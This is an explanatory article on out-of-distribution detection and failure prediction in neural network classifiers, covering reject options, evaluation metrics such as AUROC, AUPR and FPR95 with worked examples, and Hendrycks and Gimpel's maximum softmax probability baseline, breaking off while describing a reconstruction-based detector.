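# Out-of-distribution detection and failure prediction in neural network classifiers

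## Two ways a classifier can fail, and three groups of inputs

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers are now neural networks, which learn their parameters from labelled examples. A classifier can choose the wrong label for a picture much like those in its training data. It can also receive a picture of something that isn't on the list, so that any label it returns is wrong. Failure prediction means telling a classifier's wrong answers from its right ones on familiar kinds of input, while out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means spotting inputs of unfamiliar kinds. The usual method for both is to compute one number for each input and withhold the answer when that number is too low.

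Both tasks matter for safety because a classifier ordinarily gives no warning when its answer is wrong. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) treated the tasks as related problems and observed that classifiers often "fail silently", giving badly wrong answers with high confidence. Their example is a medical diagnosis model that confidently classifies difficult cases when it should flag them for a doctor. Many deployed systems accept confident predictions automatically (Shin and Kim, 2026, *A Canary in the Neural Mine*), so a confident error passes straight to whatever uses the output.

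*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of fire and smoke detection. The system has to catch real fires without raising the alarm at fog, steam or odd lighting. A false alarm caused by steam is equally unwelcome whether or not the training pictures included steam, which is one reason to consider out-of-distribution detection and failure prediction together.

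### From an image to a predicted class

Take a network that names the breed of the cat or dog in a photograph. The photograph $x$ enters as a grid of pixel values and passes through many layers of computation. The last layer but one produces a list of numbers, the features $z$, which summarise the image in a form useful for telling breeds apart. In ViT-B/16, one of the image networks that Shin and Kim study, there are 768 of them. The final layer multiplies the features by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a vector of constants $b$:

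$$v = Wz + b$$

The entries of $v$ are the logits, one for each breed. A logit can be any real number, and the breed with the highest logit is the network's answer. To turn the logits into probabilities, the network applies the softmax function, which gives breed $i$ out of $K$ breeds the probability

$$\pi_i = \frac{\exp(v_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(v_k)}$$

Suppose there are only three breeds, Siamese, Persian and beagle, and a photograph produces the logits 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, so the classifier predicts Siamese. If the Siamese logit were 6 instead of 4, its probability would be 98%. Hendrycks and Gimpel say high-confidence answers are frequent because the exponential grows this fast, so a modest change in the logits can move most of the probability onto one class.

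Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, because only the differences between them affect the result. Logits of 14, 12 and 11 give the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1. The formula has no term for "none of these", and the probabilities always add up to one over the breeds on the list, so a photograph of a car still gets breed probabilities.

Training does little to fill that gap. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is the average of $-\log \pi_y$ over the training examples, where $y$ is the correct class. Xia and Bouganis (2022) explain in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* that minimising this loss brings the softmax output towards the true probabilities of the labels given the image, averaged over images from the training distribution. The loss contains no term for cars, so the network's output for a car is a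 by-product of what it learned about cats and dogs.

### Inputs from the training distribution and from elsewhere

The training examples are samples from some probability distribution over pairs of image and label. An in-distribution (ID) input is a fresh sample from that same distribution, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. Xia and Bouganis describe the inputs of a deployed classifier as a mixture,

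$$p_{\text{mix}}(x) = \alpha\, p_{\text{tr}}(x) + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

where $p_{\text{tr}}$ is the training distribution and $\alpha$ the share of ID inputs. The person who runs the classifier does not control $\alpha$ and probably knows little about it.

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), divides shifts away from the training distribution into changes in how the inputs look and changes in what they depict. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the correct label is still one of the classifier's classes. Examples for the breed classifier are a pencil drawing of a Siamese cat and a photograph taken through a dirty lens. Under new-class shift, which the survey calls semantic shift, the inputs belong to classes that were absent from training.

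New classes may be near the training classes or far from them. For the breed classifier, a wolf is near and a car is far. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, Koo and Hwang, 2021) counts a class as near if it shares a broader category with some training class. For a classifier of lions and tigers, a leopard is therefore near, and a car or an aeroplane is far. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) instead calls a shift near if only the object in the foreground is new, and far if the whole context changes, as when a classifier of apes and bears receives a picture of a house number. The two criteria will often agree, but resemblance is a matter of degree, so any boundary between near and far is partly a convention.

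Whether a shift introduces a new class depends on the list of labels as well as the image. Jaeger and colleagues count an ape of an unseen breed as a covariate shift for their ape-and-bear classifier, because "ape" is still the right answer. Similarly, a dog of an unlisted breed is a covariate shift for a network that only tells cats from dogs, but a new class for one that names breeds. Jaeger and colleagues also count image corruptions and changes of source as covariate shifts, such as a different hospital scanner or satellite pictures from another season.

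Yang and colleagues note that most research on OOD detection concerns new classes. An unqualified "OOD input" means an input that belongs to none of the training classes. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should also reject inputs under covariate shift.

### Scores, thresholds and the reject option

A classifier with a reject option can withhold a prediction. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys such models, which Chow and Hellman were already studying in 1970. The survey describes the model as a combination of a predictor, which supplies the label, and a rejector, which determines whether the model outputs that label.

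The rejector usually compares a score $S(x)$, computed for each input, with a threshold $t$. It accepts the model's prediction if $S(x) \ge t$ and rejects the input otherwise. The simplest score is the largest softmax probability. With this score, the model would answer "Siamese" for the photograph above at a threshold of 80%, but would reject the photograph at a threshold of 90%.

A score does not have to be a probability, because only its ranking of the inputs affects which ones the model can accept or reject. Doubling every score and the threshold, for example, changes no decisions. The negative of the distance between an input's features and those of the training images can therefore serve as a score that ranks typical inputs high. An ideal score would rank every input worth keeping above every input worth rejecting, so some threshold would separate the two groups without error. In practice,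 the groups' scores overlap, so raising the threshold rejects more inputs from both.

The choice of threshold depends on the application. Hendrickx and colleagues describe methods that set it by comparing the harm from a wrong answer with the harm from a rejection, and others that set it to keep either the error rate or the share of inputs rejected below an acceptable maximum. In one application they review, breast tumour detection, the designers chose thresholds that limited the number of rejections because each rejection created work for a person.

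Hendrickx and colleagues also distinguish rejectors by the information they use. A separate rejector filters inputs before they reach the classifier, using only the input itself. It can be added to any existing classifier, but it has no access to that classifier's output. A dependent rejector uses the classifier's output or internal values, and its quality depends on how informative they are. Rejectors that use scores computed from the classifier's own softmax, logits or features are dependent. A third design trains the classifier and rejector as a single model, with rejection as one of its possible outputs.

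What happens to a rejected input depends on the surrounding system. In medical diagnosis, the case can go to a specialist. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a driving system should warn the driver and hand over control when it encounters an object or scene that was not in its training data. A food classifier that receives a selfie can just refuse it. Where time allows, a person can label the rejected inputs and add them to the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues suggest that this could reveal new types of data and sharpen the boundary between known classes.

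### Three groups and three ways to divide them

The breed classifier's inputs fall into three groups. A Siamese cat that the network labels "Siamese" is a correctly classified ID input. A Siamese cat that it labels "Persian" is a misclassified ID input. A car is an OOD input, whatever breed the network predicts. OOD inputs can't be classified correctly, because none of the network's labels fit them.

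The boundary between the first two groups depends on the network. Retraining will fix some of its mistakes on cats and perhaps introduce new ones. A car stays OOD for every network with the same list of breeds. Jaeger and colleagues capture this distinction by giving each input a "failure label", which records whether this particular classifier is wrong, and an "outlier label", which does not depend on the classifier. If a network never misclassified ID inputs, there would be no failures among them to predict, but it would still receive OOD inputs such as cars.

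Failure prediction separates correctly classified ID inputs from misclassified ones, and OOD detection separates ID inputs from OOD inputs. A third task, joint rejection, is to accept only the correctly classified ID inputs.

| Task | Correctly classified ID input | Misclassified ID input | OOD input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure prediction | keep | **reject** | not part of the task |
| OOD detection | keep | **keep** | reject |
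| Joint rejection | keep | **reject** | reject |

OOD detection and joint rejection conflict in the middle column, misclassified ID inputs. Rejecting the Siamese cat labelled "Persian" is a mistake in OOD detection, because the cat is an ID input, but it is correct in joint rejection, because it prevents a classification error. Jaeger and colleagues object that the usual test of OOD detectors rewards them for keeping ID inputs even when the classifier gets them wrong. Their objection is strongest when the stated purpose is to catch a classifier's failures, as it is in much of the OOD literature. They accept that the outlier label may be the right target when no classifier's answers are at stake.

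Joint rejection is also more lenient in that, as Xia and Bouganis observe, a score doesn't have to distinguish misclassified ID inputs from OOD inputs, because both should be rejected. A score that gives the mislabelled cat and the car the same low value isn't penalised for it, as it would be in OOD detection.

Li and colleagues divide joint rejection into two questions, whether an input is ID and, if so, whether its predicted label should be trusted. A system can use a separate score for each question or one score for both.

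### Related names

Several research communities use different names for these problems. Misclassification detection is another name for failure prediction. Selective classification also separates right answers from wrong ones, but it evaluates the classifier and reject option together, by how many inputs the system answers and how often those answers are wrong. Joint rejection extends selective classification to OOD inputs, so Xia and Bouganis call it selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data. Kim and colleagues call it unknown detection, where an "unknown" may be a tiger that the classifier mistakes for a lion.

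Open-set recognition requires a classifier to label known classes accurately and detect inputs from unknown ones. Yang and colleagues regard it as essentially the same problem as OOD detection, but tested differently. Open-set researchers usually split the classes of a single dataset, training on some and holding back the rest as unknowns. OOD detection researchers train on one dataset and take their OOD inputs from others, so the new classes tend to be far from the training classes rather than near them. Open-set researchers also generally discourage training on additional data, whereas some OOD detectors learn from collected examples of OOD inputs.

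Anomaly detection is the broader task of finding departures from some standard of normality, such as a defective part on an assembly line. The departure may be a covariate shift or a new class. Anomaly detection treats the normal data as one group and need not sort them into classes. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add that the training data may contain some anomalies, though they also find that researchers use these names interchangeably. An anomaly detector that doesn't predict classes can still detect OOD inputs, but it makes no misclassifications for failure prediction to find.

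## Measuring how well a score separates two groups: AUROC, AUPR and FPR95

Failure prediction, OOD detection and joint rejection all divide inputs into a group to keep and a group to reject, so researchers can test a score on any of the three tasks with the same formulas, changing only which inputs go into which group. They report AUROC most often. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) reviews the metrics in the OOD literature and finds no paper that leaves out AUROC. Many papers add AUPR, FPR95 or both.

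### The ROC curve and its area

All three measures come from binary classification, where one group is "positive" and the other "negative". Suppose the inputs to keep are positive. At a given threshold, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positive inputs that the system accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative inputs that it accepts:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

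Here $TP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of positives accepted and rejected, and $FP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of negatives accepted and rejected. A perfect threshold has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0. Lowering the threshold never decreases either rate. Plotting TPR against FPR at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUROC is the area under this curve.

In this example, the breed classifier receives ten inputs: five correctly classified cats and dogs (C), two misclassified ones (M) and three OOD inputs such as cars (O). Two scores rank them as follows.

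| Score | Ranking, highest score first |
|---|---|
| A | C C C O C C O M O M |
| B | C M C C M C O C O O |

In OOD detection, the seven C and M inputs are positive and the three O inputs are negative. Lowering A's threshold past the first three inputs accepts 3/7 of the positives and no negatives. The next input is OOD, so the FPR rises to 1/3 while the TPR stays at 3/7. The TPR reaches 5/7 before the second OOD input and 6/7 before the third. The curve has three horizontal steps, each 1/3 wide, at heights of 3/7, 5/7 and 6/7. The area under the curve is 14/21, or 0.67.

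The height of each step is the share of ID inputs that outrank one particular OOD input. Averaging the heights gives the probability that a random positive outranks a random negative, which is why AUROC has a simple reading in terms of pairs. With half credit for ties, as in the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), the formula is

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S^+ = S^-)$$

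where $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the scores of a random positive and a random negative. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scores average 0.5. Calling the inputs to reject positive makes no difference, provided the ranking is also turned upside down, because every pair that was in the right order still is.

### The same ranking on three tasks

Counting pairs gives the AUROC for each task. In failure prediction, score A ranks all five C inputs above both M inputs, so it orders all 10 pairs correctly. Score B orders only 4 correctly, because one M input is second in its ranking and the other is fifth.

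| | Failure prediction | OOD detection | Joint rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | C | C and M | C |
| Reject | M | O | M and O |
| AUROC of A | 10/10 = 1.00 | 14/21 = 0.67 | 23/25 = 0.92 |
| AUROC of B | 4/10 = 0.40 | 20/21 = 0.95 | 18/25 = 0.72 |

B is much better than A at OOD detection but worse at failure prediction and joint rejection. In five of the seven pairs that A gets wrong in OOD detection, it ranks a misclassified cat or dog below an OOD input. Joint rejection ignores those five pairs. Jaeger and colleagues propose leaving out misclassified ID inputs when testing a score on new classes. Comparing only C with O would give A 0.87 and B 0.93, a far smaller gap than in the usual test.

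The same dilemma can arise when choosing between trained networks. Li and colleagues trained one network on the 100-class image dataset CIFAR-100 in the standard way and another with CutMix, which combines parts of different training images. The CutMix network had the higher AUROC for detecting images of handwritten digits as OOD, but its confidence was less useful for detecting its own mistakes on CIFAR-100. A user would need to consider both results when deciding which network to deploy.

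Joint AUROC also depends on the mix of inputs to reject. It is an average of the AUROC for C against M and the AUROC for C against O, weighted by the shares of M and O among those inputs. In the example, the shares are 40% and 60%, and A has the higher joint AUROC. If more than 90% of the inputs to reject were OOD, and each score's two separate AUROCs stayed the same, B would have the higher joint AUROC. A benchmark with few OOD inputs may therefore rank the scores wrongly for a system that receives many.

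### Precision, AUPR and base rates

Recall is another name for the true positive rate, and precision is the share of the inputs called positive that really are positive:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

AUPR is the area under the curve of precision against recall. One common way to compute it is average precision. When there are no ties, this is the mean of the precision values at each positive input, going down the ranking.

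Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on which group is treated as positive. For score A in OOD detection, AUPR is 0.87 when ID inputs are positive, and 0.48 when OOD inputs are positive and the ranking is reversed. Much of the difference comes from having seven ID inputs but only three OOD inputs. In a large test set, random scores have an AUPR about equal to the share of positive inputs, so an AUPR is hard to interpret without that share.

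Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore reported AUPR both ways, along with the value for random scores. Their classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, was wrong about 5% of the time. When they used the largest softmax probability to predict these errors, the AUPR with correct answers as positive rounded to 100%, compared with 95% for random scores. With wrong answers as positive, the AUPR was 43%, compared with 5% for random scores. In a harder test, they trained a network to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* text and tried to detect words from weblogs. The AUPR with the newspaper words as positive was 88%, compared with 86% for random scores, and the AUROC was only 61%.

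Precision depends on the base rate, the share $\pi$ of all inputs that are positive:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

With OOD inputs as the positive group, a detector might flag 90% of OOD inputs and mistakenly flag 5% of ID inputs. If 5,000 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, it flags 4,500 inputs correctly and 250 by mistake, so its precision is 94.7%. If only 100 are OOD, it flags 90 correctly and 495 by mistake, and its precision falls to 15.4%. Its TPR, FPR and AUROC are the same in both cases.

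Precision measured on a test set with many positives can be far higher than precision in a deployment with few. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports a detector whose precision was 1.000 on a data collection where all the items were positive and 0.910 on one where 82% were. On a third collection, where only 10.5% were positive, its precision was 0.183, below the 0.955 that averaging the first two would suggest. The formula above predicted 0.177 from the third collection's own base rate and TPR.

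Base rates can also change which detector is preferable. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, an ensemble had 9.4 times the false positive rate of a single detector. If 1% of images were AI-generated, precision would be 0.13 for the ensemble and 0.57 for the single detector.

### Is AUPR better when positives are rare?

Hendrycks and Gimpel gave unequal base rates as a reason to report AUPR as well as AUROC, and the argument is still common. *What Information Matters?* (2026), on OOD detection in graph data, repeats that AUROC can be too optimistic when OOD inputs are rare and that AUPR is then more suitable. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general claim that AUPR is better when classes are imbalanced. They searched more than 1.5 million papers with the help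 of a language model and found that authors often made the claim without a citation or credited it to papers that did not argue for it.

Their mathematical argument rewrites both areas in terms of the false positive rate:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right] \qquad \text{AUPR} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(S>t)}\right]$$

Each formula averages over thresholds $t$ set at the scores of the positive inputs, and $P(S>t)$ is the share of all inputs that score above $t$. That share is small near the top of the ranking, so dividing by it gives false positives there more weight in AUPR, whereas AUROC weights all false positives equally. AUPR is also lower when positives are rare, but the base rate $\pi$ is the same for every detector tested on the same data.

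Score A shows this effect in OOD detection. With ID inputs as positive, its first ranking error is the O in fourth place, just above a C. Swapping those two inputs raises AUROC from 0.67 to 0.71 and AUPR from 0.87 to 0.90. Instead swapping the last two inputs, O and M, raises AUROC by the same amount but AUPR only to 0.88.

The choice of positive class therefore determines which end of a detector's ranking affects AUPR most. If the inputs to keep are positive, AUPR gives most weight to bad inputs with very high scores, which the system would accept even at a strict threshold. If the inputs to reject are positive, it gives most weight to good inputs with very low scores, which would be the first false alarms. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on how the model will be used and how serious each kind of error is, whatever the base rate. A user who wants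 to know what fraction of alarms will be false can find out more directly from the precision at the intended threshold and expected base rate.

McDermott and colleagues also warn that choosing models by AUPR can favour subgroups where positives are common. They simulated two groups, with positive rates of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly chose among small random changes to the ranking. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, while choosing by AUPR improved it in the 5% group and made it worse in the 1% group. The same could happen in failure prediction when errors are the positive class, if a medical classifier makes errors more often on one group of patients than on another.

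### FPR95, a single point on the curve

FPR95 is the share of inputs the system should reject but accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the inputs it should keep. Lower is better. In the ten-input example, the system should keep seven inputs for OOD detection. Accepting six of them would be only 86%, so the threshold must let all seven through. Score A ranks an ID input last, so the system also accepts all three OOD inputs, and the FPR95 is 3/3. With score B, it accepts only one OOD input, and the FPR95 is 1/3.

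A high AUROC can accompany a high FPR95. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, tested the largest softmax probability as a failure predictor for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The AUROC was 90%, which is "excellent" on Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale, which they describe as debatable. The FPR95 was 43%, so a threshold that kept 95% of the right answers would also have kept 43% of the wrong ones.

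Papers also disagree about what FPR95 means. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues noticed that some authors treat ID inputs as positive and others treat OOD inputs as positive, which gives two different measures the same name. Papers still use both measures. In *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. In *What Information Matters?*, it is the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Under this second definition, A's FPR95 in the example would be 4/7 instead of 3/3, and B's would be 1/7 instead of 1/3. Knowing which group a paper calls positive may not be enough to tell which definition it uses. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, treats OOD inputs as positive but sets the FPR95 threshold on 95% of the ID data.

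FPR95 is also only an estimate from a sample. With $n$ OOD images and a fixed threshold, its standard error is at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, as *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) explains. That benchmark has 655 OOD images, so the 95% margin of error is below 3.9 percentage points. Its images were 16.8 points harder to detect than those of the hardest full dataset it was compared with, a gap far too large for sample size to explain. A two-point gap between detectors deserves more caution, although testing both on the same images can make the estimate of their difference more precise than either result alone.

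### What a good result can hide

AUROC and FPR95 both average over the OOD inputs, so they depend on which inputs the test set contains. The average can hide large differences between classes. In the almond task of *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of 3.1 million images, one detector had an FPR95 of 32% on glass shards, 58% on cigarette butts and 91% on wood pellets. According to *ICONIC-444*, the OOD test sets commonly paired with ImageNet also include some ID images. When a detector correctly accepts those images, the evaluation counts this as an error, which makes its AUROC too low.

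Results can also look too good when a score is fitted with data from the same OOD dataset it is tested on. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) compares this setup with one where the test OOD data is held out of the fitting. For one score on ImageNet, FPR95 was 5% when the fitting included data from the test dataset and 35% when it didn't. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 26% to 80%. People running a classifier seldom have examples of the OOD inputs it will receive, so the held-out figures better indicate how the score would perform in use.

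A deployed system has to use a threshold, but AUROC doesn't show where to put it, and it averages performance over thresholds that nobody would choose. *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection* (Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan, 2023) raises a similar objection to other area measures of failure prediction, noting that few applications would discard more than half of their inputs. The problem also occurs outside image classification. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, several detectors have useful AUROCs for particular kinds of anomaly but weak overall results at a fixed 95% detection rate.

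Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 detectors, ODIN and SNGP, using one threshold per detector for all OOD datasets. They set each threshold to accept 95% of ID images. ODIN accepted 4% of the images from TinyImageNet, a collection of everyday objects, but 51% of those from SVHN, a collection of house numbers. SNGP accepted 14% and 5%, respectively. When they instead set the threshold using CIFAR-100 as a sample of OOD images, ODIN accepted only 17% of the SVHN images, but it also rejected 20% of the ID images.

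Another proposed measure rewards a wide gap between the groups' scores. Suppose one detector gives all ID inputs 0.9 and all OOD inputs 0.1, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Both have an AUROC of 1, but the second leaves much less room for error in placing the threshold. However, the measure changes when the scores are rescaled, a problem that the paper proposing it partly acknowledges. Stretching the second detector's scores would improve its result without changing which inputs it can separate.

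These measures also don't account for how much harm each kind of error does. For autonomous systems, the review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats avoiding missed OOD inputs as more important than a high AUROC, but warns that too many false alarms would slow the system down and make operators trust it less. FPR95 fixes the false-alarm rate on ID inputs at 5% for every application, which could be far too high for a camera that checks thousands of harmless scenes an hour. *ICONIC-444* also reports results at a 1% false-alarm rate, which shows how many more OOD inputs get through under that stricter limit.

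AUROC also doesn't measure the classifier's accuracy. *OpenworldAUC* (2025) criticises it for this as a test of systems that must first recognise whether an input belongs to a new class and then classify it. In OOD detection, AUROC would be the same even if every predicted breed were wrong, as long as the scores didn't change. In failure prediction, the groups depend on which of the classifier's answers are right, but AUROC still doesn't count how many are wrong. Zhu and colleagues therefore insist on reporting accuracy alongside AUROC. AURC includes accuracy directly, because it averages the error rate among accepted inputs.

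Conversely, a score with a poor AUROC for OOD detection may still help prevent errors. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Several detectors separated ID from OOD inputs little better than chance, but for every detector in the error analysis, rejecting the inputs it ranked most anomalous reduced prediction error in most settings. Similarly, Score A in the ten-input example is a mediocre OOD detector, but its five highest-ranked ID inputs are all correctly classified.

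## One score for both tasks: the maximum softmax probability

Researchers call the largest softmax probability the maximum softmax probability (MSP) when they use it as a score:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_i \pi_i$$

Every softmax classifier already computes this number, so using it as a score takes no retraining and no examples of OOD inputs.

In a 2017 ICLR paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel used MSP for both failure prediction and OOD detection. They found that correctly classified inputs tend to have a higher MSP than misclassified or OOD inputs. They also tried a score based on how far the whole softmax output is from a uniform distribution, and its results closely followed those of MSP.

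### Tests on images, text and speech

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested image, text and speech classifiers. They trained the image classifiers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and on the photograph datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The text classifiers classified film reviews from the website IMDB as positive or negative, sorted news stories and newsgroup posts by subject, and labelled parts of speech. The speech classifier transcribed recordings from the TIMIT collection as sequences of speech sounds.

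For failure prediction, they compared the MSPs of right and wrong answers on ordinary test data. The table gives some of their results as percentages. AUPR treats wrong answers as the positive class, so random scores would give an AUPR about equal to the error rate.

| Training data | Error rate | AUROC | AUPR for errors | Mean MSP of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.7 | 97 | 48 | 86 |
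| CIFAR-10 | 5.0 | 93 | 43 | 80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7 | 87 | 62 | 66 |
| IMDB reviews | 11.9 | 82 | 36 | 74 |
| 15 newsgroups | 7.3 | 89 | 42 | 53 |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 3.7 | 96 | 51 | 71 |

CIFAR-100 has the highest AUPR in the table and nearly the lowest AUROC. Random scores would achieve an AUPR of about 20% on CIFAR-100, because a fifth of the classifier's answers are wrong, so the AUPR of 62% is only about three times the random value. On MNIST, the AUPR of 48% is about 28 times the random value.

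The speech network has no row because a transcription can be partly right, differing from the correct sequence by one sound or by many. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore tested speech only for OOD detection.

The OOD inputs were of three kinds. Some came from other datasets, such as the SUN collection of scenes. Others belonged to classes held out of training. For example, the newsgroup classifier was trained on 15 of 20 subjects, and posts from the other five were its OOD inputs. The rest were random noise or recordings with noise mixed in.

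| Training data | OOD inputs | AUROC | Mean MSP of OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 95 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 91 | 56 |
| MNIST | Letters in various typefaces | 85 | 92 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90 | 91 |
| IMDB reviews | Product reviews | 95 | 62 |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 held-out newsgroups | 75 | 65 |
| 40 news subjects | 12 held-out subjects | 95 | 47 |
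| *Wall Street Journal* | Tweets | 80 | 81 |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Weblogs | 61 | 93 |
| TIMIT speech | Speech with background noise | 98–100 | 52–60 |

MSP did better than chance in every test, but by widely varying margins. Held-out subjects were easy to detect among news stories and much harder to detect among newsgroup posts. For the tagger trained on newspaper text, detection was worst on weblogs, which Hendrycks and Gimpel describe as unusually close to its training data. Results also differed between the two tasks for the same classifier. On the newsgroups, MSP was better at predicting errors (AUROC 89%) than at detecting new subjects (75%).

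Several of these OOD inputs would now count as covariate shift. A product review is still positive or negative, and speech recorded over background noise still consists of the same sounds. The classifier can therefore correctly label some of the inputs that the test requires a detector to reject.

In the speech test, the network predicts a "blank" symbol with high confidence at most moments in a recording and predicts a sound only briefly. An MSP that included the blank would be high for both normal and distorted recordings. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore removed the blank's logit before applying softmax, and the remaining probabilities separated the two groups almost perfectly.

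Later image experiments gave a similar range of results. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) found that softmax-based scores had AUROCs between 75% and 99% across datasets and networks. They found that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically added only 1 to 5 points. They attributed many of the failures to OOD images whose features overlap with those of the training images.

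### A poor probability but an informative ranking

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their MNIST classifier on images of Gaussian noise, whose pixel values are random draws from a normal distribution. The average MSP was 91%, although none of the images showed a digit. Anyone who took the MSP as the chance of a correct answer would trust nearly all of these predictions. The AUROC for separating the noise from correctly classified digits was still 90%, because the digits usually had an even higher MSP. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that the MSP is misleading when viewed alone, but that comparing it with the MSPs of correctly classified inputs is often enough to detect errors and OOD inputs.

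A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers with an MSP of 0.8 are right. Good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for the MSP to rank right answers above wrong ones. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, give the example of a model whose MSP is 0.9 for every right answer and 0.8 for every wrong one. The model is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.85 separates its right and wrong answers perfectly. A classifier that gives every answer an MSP of 0.95 and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its MSP cannot rank one answer above another.

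The second example also weakens one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's arguments. They cite the high average MSP of wrong answers, such as 80% on CIFAR-10, as evidence that MSP is a poor measure of confidence. In the example, wrong answers have an average MSP of 95% even though the classifier is calibrated. A high MSP on noise is better evidence, because every answer on noise is wrong.

Plaut and colleagues found the same separation between calibration and ranking in 14 chat language models. They asked multiple-choice questions from five datasets and recorded the MSP when the model named its chosen option. Most of the models were overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated. But MSP predicted errors better in the more accurate models. Its average AUROC was 52% for Falcon 7B, which answered 29% of questions correctly, and 86% for GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate model, which answered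 87% correctly. Letting the models abstain, with thresholds chosen from just 20 labelled questions, substantially improved their results under scoring rules that penalised wrong answers.

A classifier's confidence on noise also depends on the network. In the first version of their paper, from October 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel reported that a CIFAR-10 classifier gave Gaussian noise an average MSP of 98%, with an AUROC of 84% for detecting the noise. For the final version they trained a wider network for longer. The average MSP on noise fell to 77% and the AUROC rose to 97%, but the AUROC for failure prediction was 93% both times.

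### Which inputs counted as in-distribution

When Hendrycks and Gimpel introduce the measures, they say the ID group in their OOD tests consists of correctly classified test inputs, but in their account of the image experiments they say they used all test inputs.

The reported base rates favour the first description. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 10,000 test images, so if the ID group included all of them, both datasets would make up the same share of the inputs when mixed with the same number of noise images. The reported shares are 49% for CIFAR-10 and 43% for CIFAR-100. Leaving out misclassified images would explain the difference, because the CIFAR-100 classifier makes more mistakes. In the first version, it misclassified 25.1% of test images, and the remaining 7,490 would be 43% of a test set that also contained 10,000 noise images.

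This affects how readers should compare the results with later ones, since OOD detection now normally counts every ID input as one to keep. If $e$ is the classifier's error rate, the AUROC for all ID inputs is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{all}} = (1-e)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + e\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

where the two terms on the right compare OOD inputs with correctly classified and misclassified ID inputs, respectively. Suppose MSP could not distinguish misclassified images from SUN scenes at all, so that $\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$ was 50%. If the published figures are for correctly classified images only, counting all ID images would lower the AUROC from 95% to about 93% for CIFAR-10, and from 91% to about 83% for CIFAR-100.

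Restricting the ID group to correctly classified inputs also makes the two tasks look more alike. The score should then accept the same inputs in both tests, which differ only in the inputs it should reject.

### A detector that reconstructs the input

Hendrycks and Gimpel built a second detector to find out whether a network contains useful information that MSP misses. They first trained a network to classify its input and, through a part called a decoder, to reconstruct that input from its internal features. They then froze these layers and added an "abnormality module", a set of new layers that use the squared differences between the input and its reconstruction. They trained the module to tell clean training examples from distorted copies, so its output measures how normal an input appears.

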